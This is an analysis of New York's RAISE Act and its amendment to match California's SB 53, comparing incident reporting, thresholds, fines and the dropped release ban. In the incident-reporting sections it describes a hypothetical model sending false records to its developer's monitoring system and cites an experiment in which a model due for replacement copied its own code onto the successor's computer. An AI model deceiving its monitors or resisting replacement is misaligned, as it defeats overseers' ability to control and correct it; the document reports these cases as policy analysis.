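# Alex Bores's defense of the RAISE Act against alignment with California's SB 53

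## The two bills and Bores's case for regulation

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That September, California enacted its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Industry groups and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then pressed the legislature to adopt California's text, while Bores argued for going further. The June bill differs a good deal from the amended law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

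### How Bores drafted the June bill

Bores represents Manhattan's East Side. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade. He spent more than four of those years at the data analytics company Palantir, which he left because of its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations*. In 2026 he ran for Congress on AI regulation and lost. He has since founded Who Decides, a nonprofit on AI policy, according to Gioino's *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (2026).

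Bores told Tech Brew, for *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, that he sent a first draft of the RAISE Act to all the major developers in August 2024, collected their markups, and sent out a second draft in December. He introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, took more comments, and amended it in May and again in June. In a spring 2025 interview with podcast host Nathan Labenz, Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, he estimated that he had accepted about 90 percent of what the companies asked for.

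The last round of amendments removed two of the four requirements Bores had described to Labenz. He had listed a safety plan, a review of that plan by an outside party, disclosure of serious incidents, and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, and he thought all four "pretty required". An earlier print from the New York State Senate still required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, and it protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither the audit requirement nor the whistleblower protection.

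In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an op-ed written after California had enacted SB 53, Bores summarized the four remaining duties: companies must publish a safety plan, follow it, disclose critical safety incidents, and not release a model that their own tests show to be unreasonably dangerous. The statute's release ban is wider than his summary, since it does not depend on the company's own tests. The state attorney general can sue a company that fails in any of these duties.

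Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). Bores wrote that a majority of Republicans and nearly every Democrat supported it.

### The models and harms in question

The duties apply to "large developers" of "frontier models". A frontier model is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The June bill added cost conditions to this definition and also covered some models made through knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities.

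The June bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's model. The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a human wrongdoer inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the wrongdoer's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

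These terms are narrow. Bores warned in the op-ed of criminals who turn AI security tools against company systems, but an attack that people direct step by step would probably fall outside the second route. He told Labenz that the bill did not require developers to consider cyber risk, and that "maybe that ship has sailed".

### The race to the bottom

Bores's general argument begins with two imaginary companies. Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two and then one for the models after that. Neither company wants to cause harm, but longer testing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Bores wrote that labs were already shortening their safety evaluations.

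Bores believes promises do not solve this, because a company that keeps its promise still loses to one that doesn't. The leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments during the Biden administration, and he wrote that they had failed to meet them. On the night the bill passed, he posted that developers had promised to keep people safe and that the bill would ensure they kept the promise. O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025) reprinted the post.

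Bores therefore supports a legal minimum. If every large developer has to meet it, Company B can no longer gain by going below it. Bores told Labenz he was thinking of the moment when a company is two months behind a rival and someone suggests skipping a test. A plan the company wrote earlier, without that pressure, would then bind it. He compared the situation to that of tobacco and oil companies that kept selling their products after their own research had shown the damage those products did.

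The difficulty is that the June bill's minimum did not include any particular test or length of testing, and Bores said openly that developers would largely "grade their own homework". Company B could therefore write a three-month plan and follow it exactly. The bill limited this approach by requiring the plan to describe reasonable protections and by applying the release ban even to a company that had followed its plan. In the spring, Bores had also relied on the outside audit to catch thin plans, but the audit requirement was dropped. By his own reasoning, a law that only required each company to publish a plan and follow it would do much less to slow the race.

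His accounts of how the companies behave also conflict somewhat. In March 2025 he told City & State that most of them were already mostly in compliance with the bill. In the op-ed he described them as breaking their commitments and undercutting each other. Both can be true if the law is meant to hold companies to their present practice once the pressure rises, which is roughly how he put it to Labenz. But then the case for the law depends on evidence that companies retreat from that practice under pressure, and the op-ed gives no specific example.

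### Comparisons with cybersecurity and Europe

Bores cited New York's data-security laws as evidence that a legal floor works. In 2017 the state imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial institutions. The SHIELD Act of 2019 extended data-security duties to any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Companies must run a security program, document it and notify the authorities of breaches. According to Bores, the attorney general has won lawsuits and settlements under these laws, New Yorkers' data is safer, and the financial industry has stayed in New York.

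The comparison with the SHIELD Act counters the prediction that any regulation will drive companies out, but it shows less about how heavy the burden is. A business cannot escape the SHIELD Act by moving its office, because the duties apply wherever New Yorkers' data is held. The June bill likewise covered any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York. As for safety, lawsuits and settlements show that the state enforced its rules, but not that breaches became rarer, and Bores gave no figures on that.

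AI also differs from data security in how much experience there is to learn from. Data breaches are common, and investigating them has taught companies and courts over the years which precautions count as reasonable. There is no comparable record of AI systems causing 100 deaths. Labenz pressed Bores on how a developer could know it had tested enough when the methods for finding out what a model can do keep changing. Bores fell back on the law's "reasonable person" standard, an answer he himself called "totally unsatisfying". He argued that any more specific rule might be out of date in six months, which is fair, but developers still don't know how much testing is enough.

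The precedent also covers only part of the bill. As Bores describes them, the cybersecurity laws have counterparts for writing a safety plan, following it and reporting incidents, but not for the release ban. SB 53 also contains those three duties, so the cybersecurity record supports what the two bills had in common better than it supports the ban, which only New York's had. *Another Voice* (Bores and Spence, 2025), an op-ed Bores wrote with the president of a public employees' union, compares the bill to building codes. That comparison fits the ban better, because a building code can keep an unsafe building from opening. But inspectors have settled ways to measure whether a beam will hold, and there are no equally settled ways to measure whether an AI model is safe.

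In August 2025 Bores pointed to a more recent example in Europe. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that goes with the European Union's AI Act. Opponents had said that safeguards like those in the RAISE Act were bad for business or impossible to follow. In a joint statement that Gounardes published, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), the two sponsors said the companies' signatures made clear "that was always a lie".

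This is a good argument against the claim that compliance is impossible, but only for the duties that the Code and the June bill share. A company can accept one set of rules and have honest objections to another, particularly to a ban on release. Signing the Code also does not show that a company will keep its word, and Bores himself argued for legislation because voluntary commitments fail. The two arguments are compatible only if the Code is evidence of what developers can do and the purpose of the law is to make them do it.

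### California's SB 53

New York's bill and California's both grew out of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024. Like the June bill, it contained a release ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from large AI companies. Bores told Labenz that he began drafting his own bill by studying the public debate over SB 1047, and that he accepted about 95 percent of the criticisms.

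After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their final report, published on June 17, 2025, endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the report. His office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and that it imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. His office also contrasted the bill with Europe's approach, under which companies give their safety plans to a government agency in private. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

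The RAISE Act was stronger than SB 53 on fines, the speed of incident reports and the release ban, and its supporters often described it as the stronger of the two bills. But Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that SB 53 requires more in several places.

Whistleblower protection is the clearest example. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees working on critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The June bill had no such protections, although Bores had called whistleblower protection "extremely core" to his bill weeks before it passed.

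SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of what outside evaluators did. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, whereas the June bill placed no duties on them. The June bill required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but not to publish those records.

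The two bills are harder to compare on a company's internal use of its own models. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months. Gluck finds no such requirement in the June bill. But the June bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development and evaluation, so its release ban could have applied to internal use. SB 53's definition covers only making a model available to others. Bores told Labenz that he intended the ban to cover internal use because he thought more of the risk now came from internal deployments.

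Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if a single incident, with a frontier model playing a part, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The law's casualty threshold is lower than New York's 100, so it brings more cases under the law, although Gluck calls it the higher one. SB 53 also explicitly lists cyberattacks and models that evade the control of their developer or user, and it leaves out New York's conditions about human wrongdoers.

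Replacing New York's text entirely with California's would therefore have removed some of Bores's provisions and added others, including one he had wanted but lost.

### Chapter amendments

The swap was possible because a New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill with its sponsors and sign it on condition that the legislature enacts those changes early in the next session, in a follow-up bill called a chapter amendment. In most states a governor signs a bill or vetoes it. Bores presented New York's process to Labenz as a strength because the bill that passed in June could still be changed if the field changed between June and December. He offered to replace even his definition of a frontier model if industry and academia agreed on a better one.

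The same procedure gives a governor considerable leverage, since sponsors who refuse her changes risk a veto. No rule requires the changes to be small. According to the New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary*, the chapter amendment to the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, repeals the entire article that the June bill added to state law and replaces it with a new one.

- **June 12, 2025:** Both houses of New York's legislature pass the June bill.
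- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53 in California.
- **December 19, 2025:** Hochul signs the June bill, ten days after receiving it, on condition that the legislature amend it.
- **January 6, 2026:** Bores introduces the chapter amendment in the Assembly.
- **January 1, 2027:** The amended law takes effect.

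## Incident reporting: 72 hours or 15 days

The clearest difference between the amended law and SB 53 is the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Bores kept the short deadline from the June bill, but the amended law follows California on which events developers must report, so it excludes most of the near misses the June bill would have covered.

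The table compares the June bill with SB 53 and with the amended law. The text of SB 53 comes from an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the text of the amended law comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Hochul's draft has no column because its text came almost word for word from SB 53. It would have used California's deadline and definition, and a New York agency would have received the reports.

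| | June bill | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Critical harm, or any of four kinds of event that give "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of it | Three kinds of event that cause harm, plus deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred | Discovering the incident | Determining that the incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
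| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, plus a 24-hour notice if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour notice if there is imminent danger |
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | Attorney general and the state homeland security division | California's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |

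### The clock

SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident. A company that suspects an incident could argue that it has not discovered one until its investigation is finished, and only then start counting its 15 days. New York's "reasonable belief" trigger makes this argument harder, because the 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts to support the belief, even if it has not reached a conclusion. The gap between the two states' deadlines could therefore be longer than 12 days in practice.

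In the most urgent cases, however, SB 53 set a shorter deadline than the June bill. If a developer finds that an incident has put people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. It must still send the ordinary report within 15 days, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The June bill had no 24-hour rule, so New York gained one by copying California's text.

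The June bill required only large developers to report incidents. The amended law, like SB 53, extends that duty to every company that has trained a frontier model or started training one, but the attorney general can fine only the large ones for failing to report.

### What counts as an incident

The June bill's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), began with any known case of critical harm. It then added four kinds of event that might come before such harm:

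- a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested;
- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of model weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorized use of a model.

Model weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. An event on the list was reportable only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". AI agents often take steps that no user specifically asked for, so without this condition the first item could have covered a good deal of ordinary behavior. The bill did not define "demonstrable evidence", so companies would have had to decide for themselves what qualified.

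SB 53's shorter list covers four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or removal, if death or bodily injury results. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

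California chose this narrower approach late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The amended RAISE Act's definition matches SB 53's word for word, so New York adopted California's compromise.

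This is easy to miss because Gluck's comparison of SB 53 with the amended law still lists "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk as part of New York's threshold. That phrase is in the June bill but not in the amended text. The comparison correctly describes the two states' definitions as identical.

### Stolen weights

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers, and no one has yet come to any harm.

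The June bill's list included theft of weights, so the developer would have had to report this theft only if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be hard to argue that the theft gave no such evidence. The developer would then have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the homeland security division. If the developer had already published the weights for anyone to download, the theft would probably have added no risk and required no report.

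Under SB 53, Hochul's draft and the amended law, the developer does not have to report the theft. If the thieves later use the model and even one person is injured as a result, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and the developer then has 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York to report it. By then the theft may be months old, and New York's shorter deadline cannot make up for the delay.

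The 24-hour rule does not fill this gap, because it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have read it more broadly. In its analysis, the committee gave the example of a developer that must alert law enforcement after discovering that a model helped develop a bioweapon. But an unused weapon has arguably caused no harm yet, and it is not obvious which of the four categories would cover it.

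A company could still commit itself to reporting thefts. The amended law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents, so a promise in the framework to notify the authorities of any theft would be binding. But the law does not require that promise, and Bores's argument about the race to the bottom gives a reason to expect that some companies won't make it.

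### A model that deceives its developer

Suppose a deployed model sends its developer's monitoring system false records, which hide that it is giving users expert help with a chemical weapon. The developer finds out before anyone makes the weapon.

The June bill would probably have covered this as behavior no user had requested, a critical failure of a technical control, or both, and the deadline would have been 72 hours. SB 53 covers it under the deception category, with a 15-day deadline, and Hochul's draft would have done the same. The amended law combines California's category with New York's deadline, so the report is due within 72 hours. For this incident, Bores's side secured a report up to 12 days earlier, and possibly earlier still because of the "reasonable belief" trigger.

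The deception category has limits that the June bill did not have. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to users is not enough. The category also excludes deception during an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it. This is understandable, because a company that had to report every successful test might run fewer of them. But most of the public evidence of such deception comes from tests. To support its concern about loss of control, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited several research findings, including an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. A developer that saw the same behavior in a similar experiment today would probably not have to report it in either state.

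SB 53 requires developers to report deception because of the added risk, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Some press accounts describe the law as covering only harm that has already happened, which is right about stolen weights but wrong about deception. The 24-hour rule also concerns future danger, although an incident must already have taken place. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three categories of incident and mistakenly leaves out deception. It also describes reporting as a duty of large frontier developers, when SB 53 places it on all frontier developers.

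### Arguments about speed

Bores has said little in public about why the deadline should be 72 hours rather than, say, a week. His comparison with cybersecurity laws suggests one reason, which is that early notice of a breach gives other people time to protect themselves.

But the comparison supports the June bill's definition better than the amended law's. A company that loses its customers' data has to report the breach even if no one has misused the data yet. The closest equivalent in AI is the theft of model weights, which the amended law doesn't require a developer to report until someone is injured.

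The main objection to a 72-hour deadline is that reports may be premature. Three days after a strange event, a developer may not know whether its model deceived the monitoring system or the system broke. Establishing whether catastrophic risk has materially increased may take weeks of testing. Officials could receive reports of events that turn out not to be incidents.

The amended law reduces this problem in several ways. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can file an amended report when it learns more, which the June bill did not expressly allow. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that reports an incident can also argue later that someone else was responsible for the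 harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, credit the governor with this last protection, but the June bill already contained it.

Under the amended law, duplicate filing is a real but probably small burden. A company that operates in both states must report the same incident twice, but the definitions are identical and the reports require the same four pieces of information, so it can write one report by New York's deadline and send it to both states. The June bill would have been more of a burden because a company would have had to check each event against two different definitions. This is a good argument for a common definition, but it does not show that New York also needed California's deadline.

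Neither state accepts a report filed with the other in place of its own. Both can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own for developers to follow instead, though New York then also requires a copy of each report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials compare incidents across states, but companies would still have to meet each state's filing rules.

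It is also unclear what the state will do with a report, and receiving one 12 days earlier is less useful if officials have no plan for the days that follow. DIGIT must review developers' reports and may pass them to other agencies, but the amended law does not give it a procedure for deciding which reports are urgent, or the power to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. New York's statement of purpose is also more modest than California's. SB 53's findings describe reporting as a way for government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's version of the same sentence has only "monitor effectively".

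There is little evidence yet to settle the matter. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

### DIGIT and its portal

Under the June bill, incident reports would have gone straight to the attorney general, who enforces the law. They now go to DIGIT, which must consider forwarding them to the attorney general but does not have to forward them. DIGIT is new and was still hiring in the fall of 2026. Hochul announced its first full-time employee that September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Large developers will share its running costs, so it may be able to grow without competing for other state funds.

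DIGIT opened its online portal for registration on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Each large developer must file a statement with its business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years. SB 53 does not require registration. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

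DIGIT will also oversee incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The amended law requires a way for both developers and the public to report incidents, although DIGIT can choose whether to review the public's reports. The June bill did not provide a way for the public to report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's portal, which accepts confidential reports from developers and the public.

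### Confidential reports

The amended law exempts incident reports, including any copies that DIGIT sends to other agencies, from New York's public records law. SB 53 has a similar exemption. The June bill had no exemption for incident reports, so a journalist could have requested a report under the ordinary rules.

There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A report on how a model got past its developer's monitoring could help other people do the same, and companies may be more candid if competitors and the press can't read their reports. But confidentiality also means a company has less to lose by cutting its testing, because an incident won't hurt its reputation if customers and investors don't learn which company was involved.

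The public will get an annual summary instead. Starting January 1, 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an aggregated, anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed. An incident in January 2027 could therefore stay out of public view for a year. Because there are so few frontier developers, DIGIT may also have to leave out much of the detail to keep companies from being identified.

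### Rulemaking and near misses

DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the law. It can also consider further reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency, such as follow-up information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. Spangler reports that Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Such a requirement would go well beyond the reporting and publication rules that the statute mentions.

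New York might be able to use the rulemaking power to recover some of what the June bill covered. DIGIT cannot rewrite the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it could try to require a separate report when someone steals model weights. A developer would have a serious objection, because the legislature replaced a definition that included such thefts with one that did not, but the statute's list of possible requirements is explicitly open-ended. DIGIT could more safely use its annual report, which must include any changes to the law it recommends, to ask the legislature to cover near misses again.

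## Which companies are covered, what fines they face and whether unsafe models may be released

Bores gave up much more on scope, fines and the release ban than on incident reporting. City & State (2025) described the final text as California's law with a handful of changes to strengthen it. The only sizable one that affects these three provisions is a higher fine for repeat violations.

| | June bill | SB 53 | Amended law |
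|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | A company that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same as SB 53 |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if their own training cost over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
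| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Only in whistleblower cases | No |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No |

Issie Lapowsky reported in the AI publication Transformer that Hochul's draft followed California on revenue, distillation, fines and whether to ban the release of unsafe models. The sources were two unnamed people who had reviewed the governor's edits.

### Spending or revenue

Under the June bill, whether a company was covered depended on how much its models cost to train. A frontier model generally had to use more than 10^26 operations and have a computing cost above $100 million. The New York State Senate's text required developers to value that computing at average cloud prices, so a company could not lower the figure by owning its chips. The figure included only the final training run, not failed runs, experiments or salaries. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB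 53* describes the $100 million threshold for large developers as annual spending, but the bill did not specify a time period.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not depend on cost. The law identifies large developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of their affiliates, and the amended RAISE Act does the same.

The argument for a spending test is that a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which people in the field think is doing large training runs without revenue. Bores told Transformer that companies should know they will be held to a minimum safety standard even when they need to raise money. A lab that depends on investment is under at least as much pressure to raise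 money as one with customers.

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53. This is a weak argument against the June bill, because a company that spends $100 million on one training run is neither small nor obviously behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledged in the findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A better argument for a revenue threshold is that revenue is easier to check, because accountants already calculate it, while the June bill relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate of its computing cost.

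Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the switch to a revenue test as narrowing the group of large developers. The switch does exclude labs without revenue. If Safe Superintelligence had trained a frontier model costing over $100 million, it would have had every duty in the June bill. Under SB 53 and the amended law, it would have only the duties that apply to every frontier developer, such as incident reports and basic transparency reports. It would not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments, and neither law would let the attorney general fine it for breaking the duties it has.

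Transformer doesn't mention that both versions of New York's law apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which weakens the example. A lab that trains its models elsewhere and doesn't offer them to anyone could fall outside both versions, however much it spends.

The change adds duties for a rich company with a cheaper model. For example, a company with $2 billion in revenue might train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $60 million. The June bill would have placed no duties on the company, because the model cost too little to count as a frontier model. SB 53 and the amended law impose their full duties. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be in this position, so the June bill's fixed $100 million threshold would have excluded more and more models of the size it was written to cover.

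### Distilled models

Distillation can give a cheap model abilities that were expensive to develop the first time, which is a problem for any law that relies on training cost or computing power. The June bill therefore counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million. The larger model it was distilled from also had to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

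A small company that distilled one such model for $6 million would still have had no duties under the June bill. Its model would have been a frontier model, but the duties applied only to large developers, and the company would have had to make 17 models at that price to pass the $100 million spending threshold.

The distillation clause mattered more for companies that had already crossed the threshold. If a large developer distilled its best model into a smaller one for $6 million, the safety plan, incident reporting and release ban would have applied to the smaller model too. SB 53 and the amended law count the computing used for a model's original training and later modifications, but they don't mention the computing used for a separate model whose outputs served as training material. A $6 million training run would almost certainly use far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the distilled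 model would normally fall outside both laws, even if a large developer made it.

According to Lapowsky, the clause was meant to keep companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly used distillation, subject to New York's rules. An unnamed source said of Hochul's draft, "They just let China off the hook." Lapowsky does not attribute the remark to Bores.

The remark overstates what the June bill would have done. DeepSeek would have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, and a company that competes by training cheaply might not have. The attorney general would also have had to show that the model DeepSeek copied met the bill's cost and computing thresholds, and that model's developer might have kept those figures secret. SB 53 and the amended law do not exempt foreign companies. A Chinese company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations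 and offers it in New York has to report incidents there, and it has the full set of duties if its revenue is high enough. The amendments did drop the June bill's coverage of cheap distilled models from large developers, including American ones.

### The size of the fines

The table compares the maximum fines with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the minimum for a company to count as large under SB 53 and the amended law.

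| Maximum fine | Where it applies | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | SB 53; first violation under the amended law | 0.2% | About 18 hours |
| $3 million | Later violations under the amended law | 0.6% | About 2 days |
| $10 million | First violation under the June bill | 2% | About 7 days |
| $30 million | Later violations under the June bill | 6% | About 22 days |

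The New York State Senate's signing announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the $3 million fine for repeat violations among the protections that go beyond California's. That fine does exceed California's, but it is a tenth of what the legislature passed in June, and the fine for a first violation is no higher than California's.

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of not being caught. Publishing a document or filing an incident report costs a company of this size little, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make it comply. Delaying a product costs more. Suppose the company's safety framework promises another month of testing, and skipping it would bring in an extra $5 million. The company would still profit from skipping it even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine under the amended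 law, for a first or a later violation. Under the June bill, it would have lost money on a first violation if the state had sought the full $10 million.

Even the June fines were small for the largest companies. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have paid at most 0.06 percent of it for a repeat violation. The attorney general's power to ask a court to stop the violation was probably a greater threat to such a company, but the amended law omits it. The amended law preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general may still be able to seek a court order under one of those.

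The need for consistent rules across states does little to explain the lower fines. A company that obeys both laws pays neither fine, so different maximums would not have made compliance harder. A stronger argument is that lower fines are proportionate, since most of the remaining duties concern publishing and reporting. But the amended law also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and doing so can cost far more than the fine for not complying.

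### The ban on releasing unsafe models

The amended RAISE Act omits the original bill's ban on large developers deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Future of Privacy Forum calls the ban's removal perhaps the most significant change to the bill. The amended law also omits a separate requirement for appropriate safeguards against the same risk before deployment.

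Bores's summary and Transformer both described the ban as depending on a company's own tests, but the provision itself did not mention tests.

Bores's version would have allowed a developer to release a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, because no test would have found a danger. That would give companies a reason not to test. The actual wording removed that reason, since the risk counted whether or not the company had measured it.

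On the other hand, a developer could test a model thoroughly, find little risk and release it, and the attorney general could still argue in court that the risk was unreasonable. Companies therefore had more reason to worry about the text than Bores's summary suggested. But Gluck goes too far in listing the ban under "strict liability", which normally means responsibility regardless of how careful someone was. A court judging whether a risk was "unreasonable" would usually consider the developer's precautions.

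Opponents could fairly say that the standard gave the attorney general too much discretion. The bill gave no figure at which the remaining risk became unreasonable, so two careful evaluators could disagree about a model whose safety filters block 99 percent of requests for help with a chemical weapon but which a persistent user can sometimes get around. It was also unclear whether releasing the model "would create" a risk if an equally capable model was already available. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", and that this was a common issue for many laws. A judge would have made the final decision, but a company would have had to decide whether to release its model before any ruling.

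Hochul made a broader version of this complaint in her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, writing that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She said she had agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications", including frameworks with standardized criteria. The amendment did clarify the safety plans by listing ten subjects that a framework has to address, but it deleted the release ban without replacing it with a clearer version.

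Bores had emphasized before the December talks that developers would write their own plans. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about specificity for the plans, because a company can choose tests and limits it understands. It doesn't work for the ban, which applied even to a company that had followed its plan.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but the release ban named no tests. Its general wording would have kept it from going out of date in that way, but also made it hard to apply.

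The legislature could have tried a middle option, such as banning the release of any model that exceeds the company's own published risk limits without the promised safeguards. The amended law partly does this, because a company breaks the law if it releases a model that its framework promises to hold back. Lapowsky wrote that the text Hochul proposed would not stop a company from releasing a model that failed its safety tests, which is right unless the company's framework makes such a promise.

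But companies can change their frameworks. Under the text from the New York State Assembly (2026), a large developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. A company under pressure from a rival could therefore weaken a promise, release the model, and tell the public afterward, without needing anyone to accept its reasons. Bores wanted companies to be bound by plans they had made before the pressure began, but this procedure lets them change those plans in response to it.

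The amended law still prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without registering with DIGIT and paying its share of the office's costs. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs.

### The RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a bill, S10731, that would restore versions of several lost provisions. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. This threshold is meant to include well-funded companies that have not released a product.

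The new threshold is also based on spending, but it is much higher. A lab with no revenue that had spent $300 million on frontier training would have been a large developer under the June bill but would not be covered by the new one. A small company with a single $6 million distilled model would not be covered either.

The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. The June bill left each developer to work out in advance whether its release was lawful. Under a court order, a company would at least know what it had to stop doing, although judges would still need a standard for deciding when a model was dangerous enough to justify one. DIGIT would also gain the power to limit the computing used for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That power goes well beyond anything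 in the June bill, and if Hochul found "unreasonable risk" too vague, she could easily object to it for the same reason.

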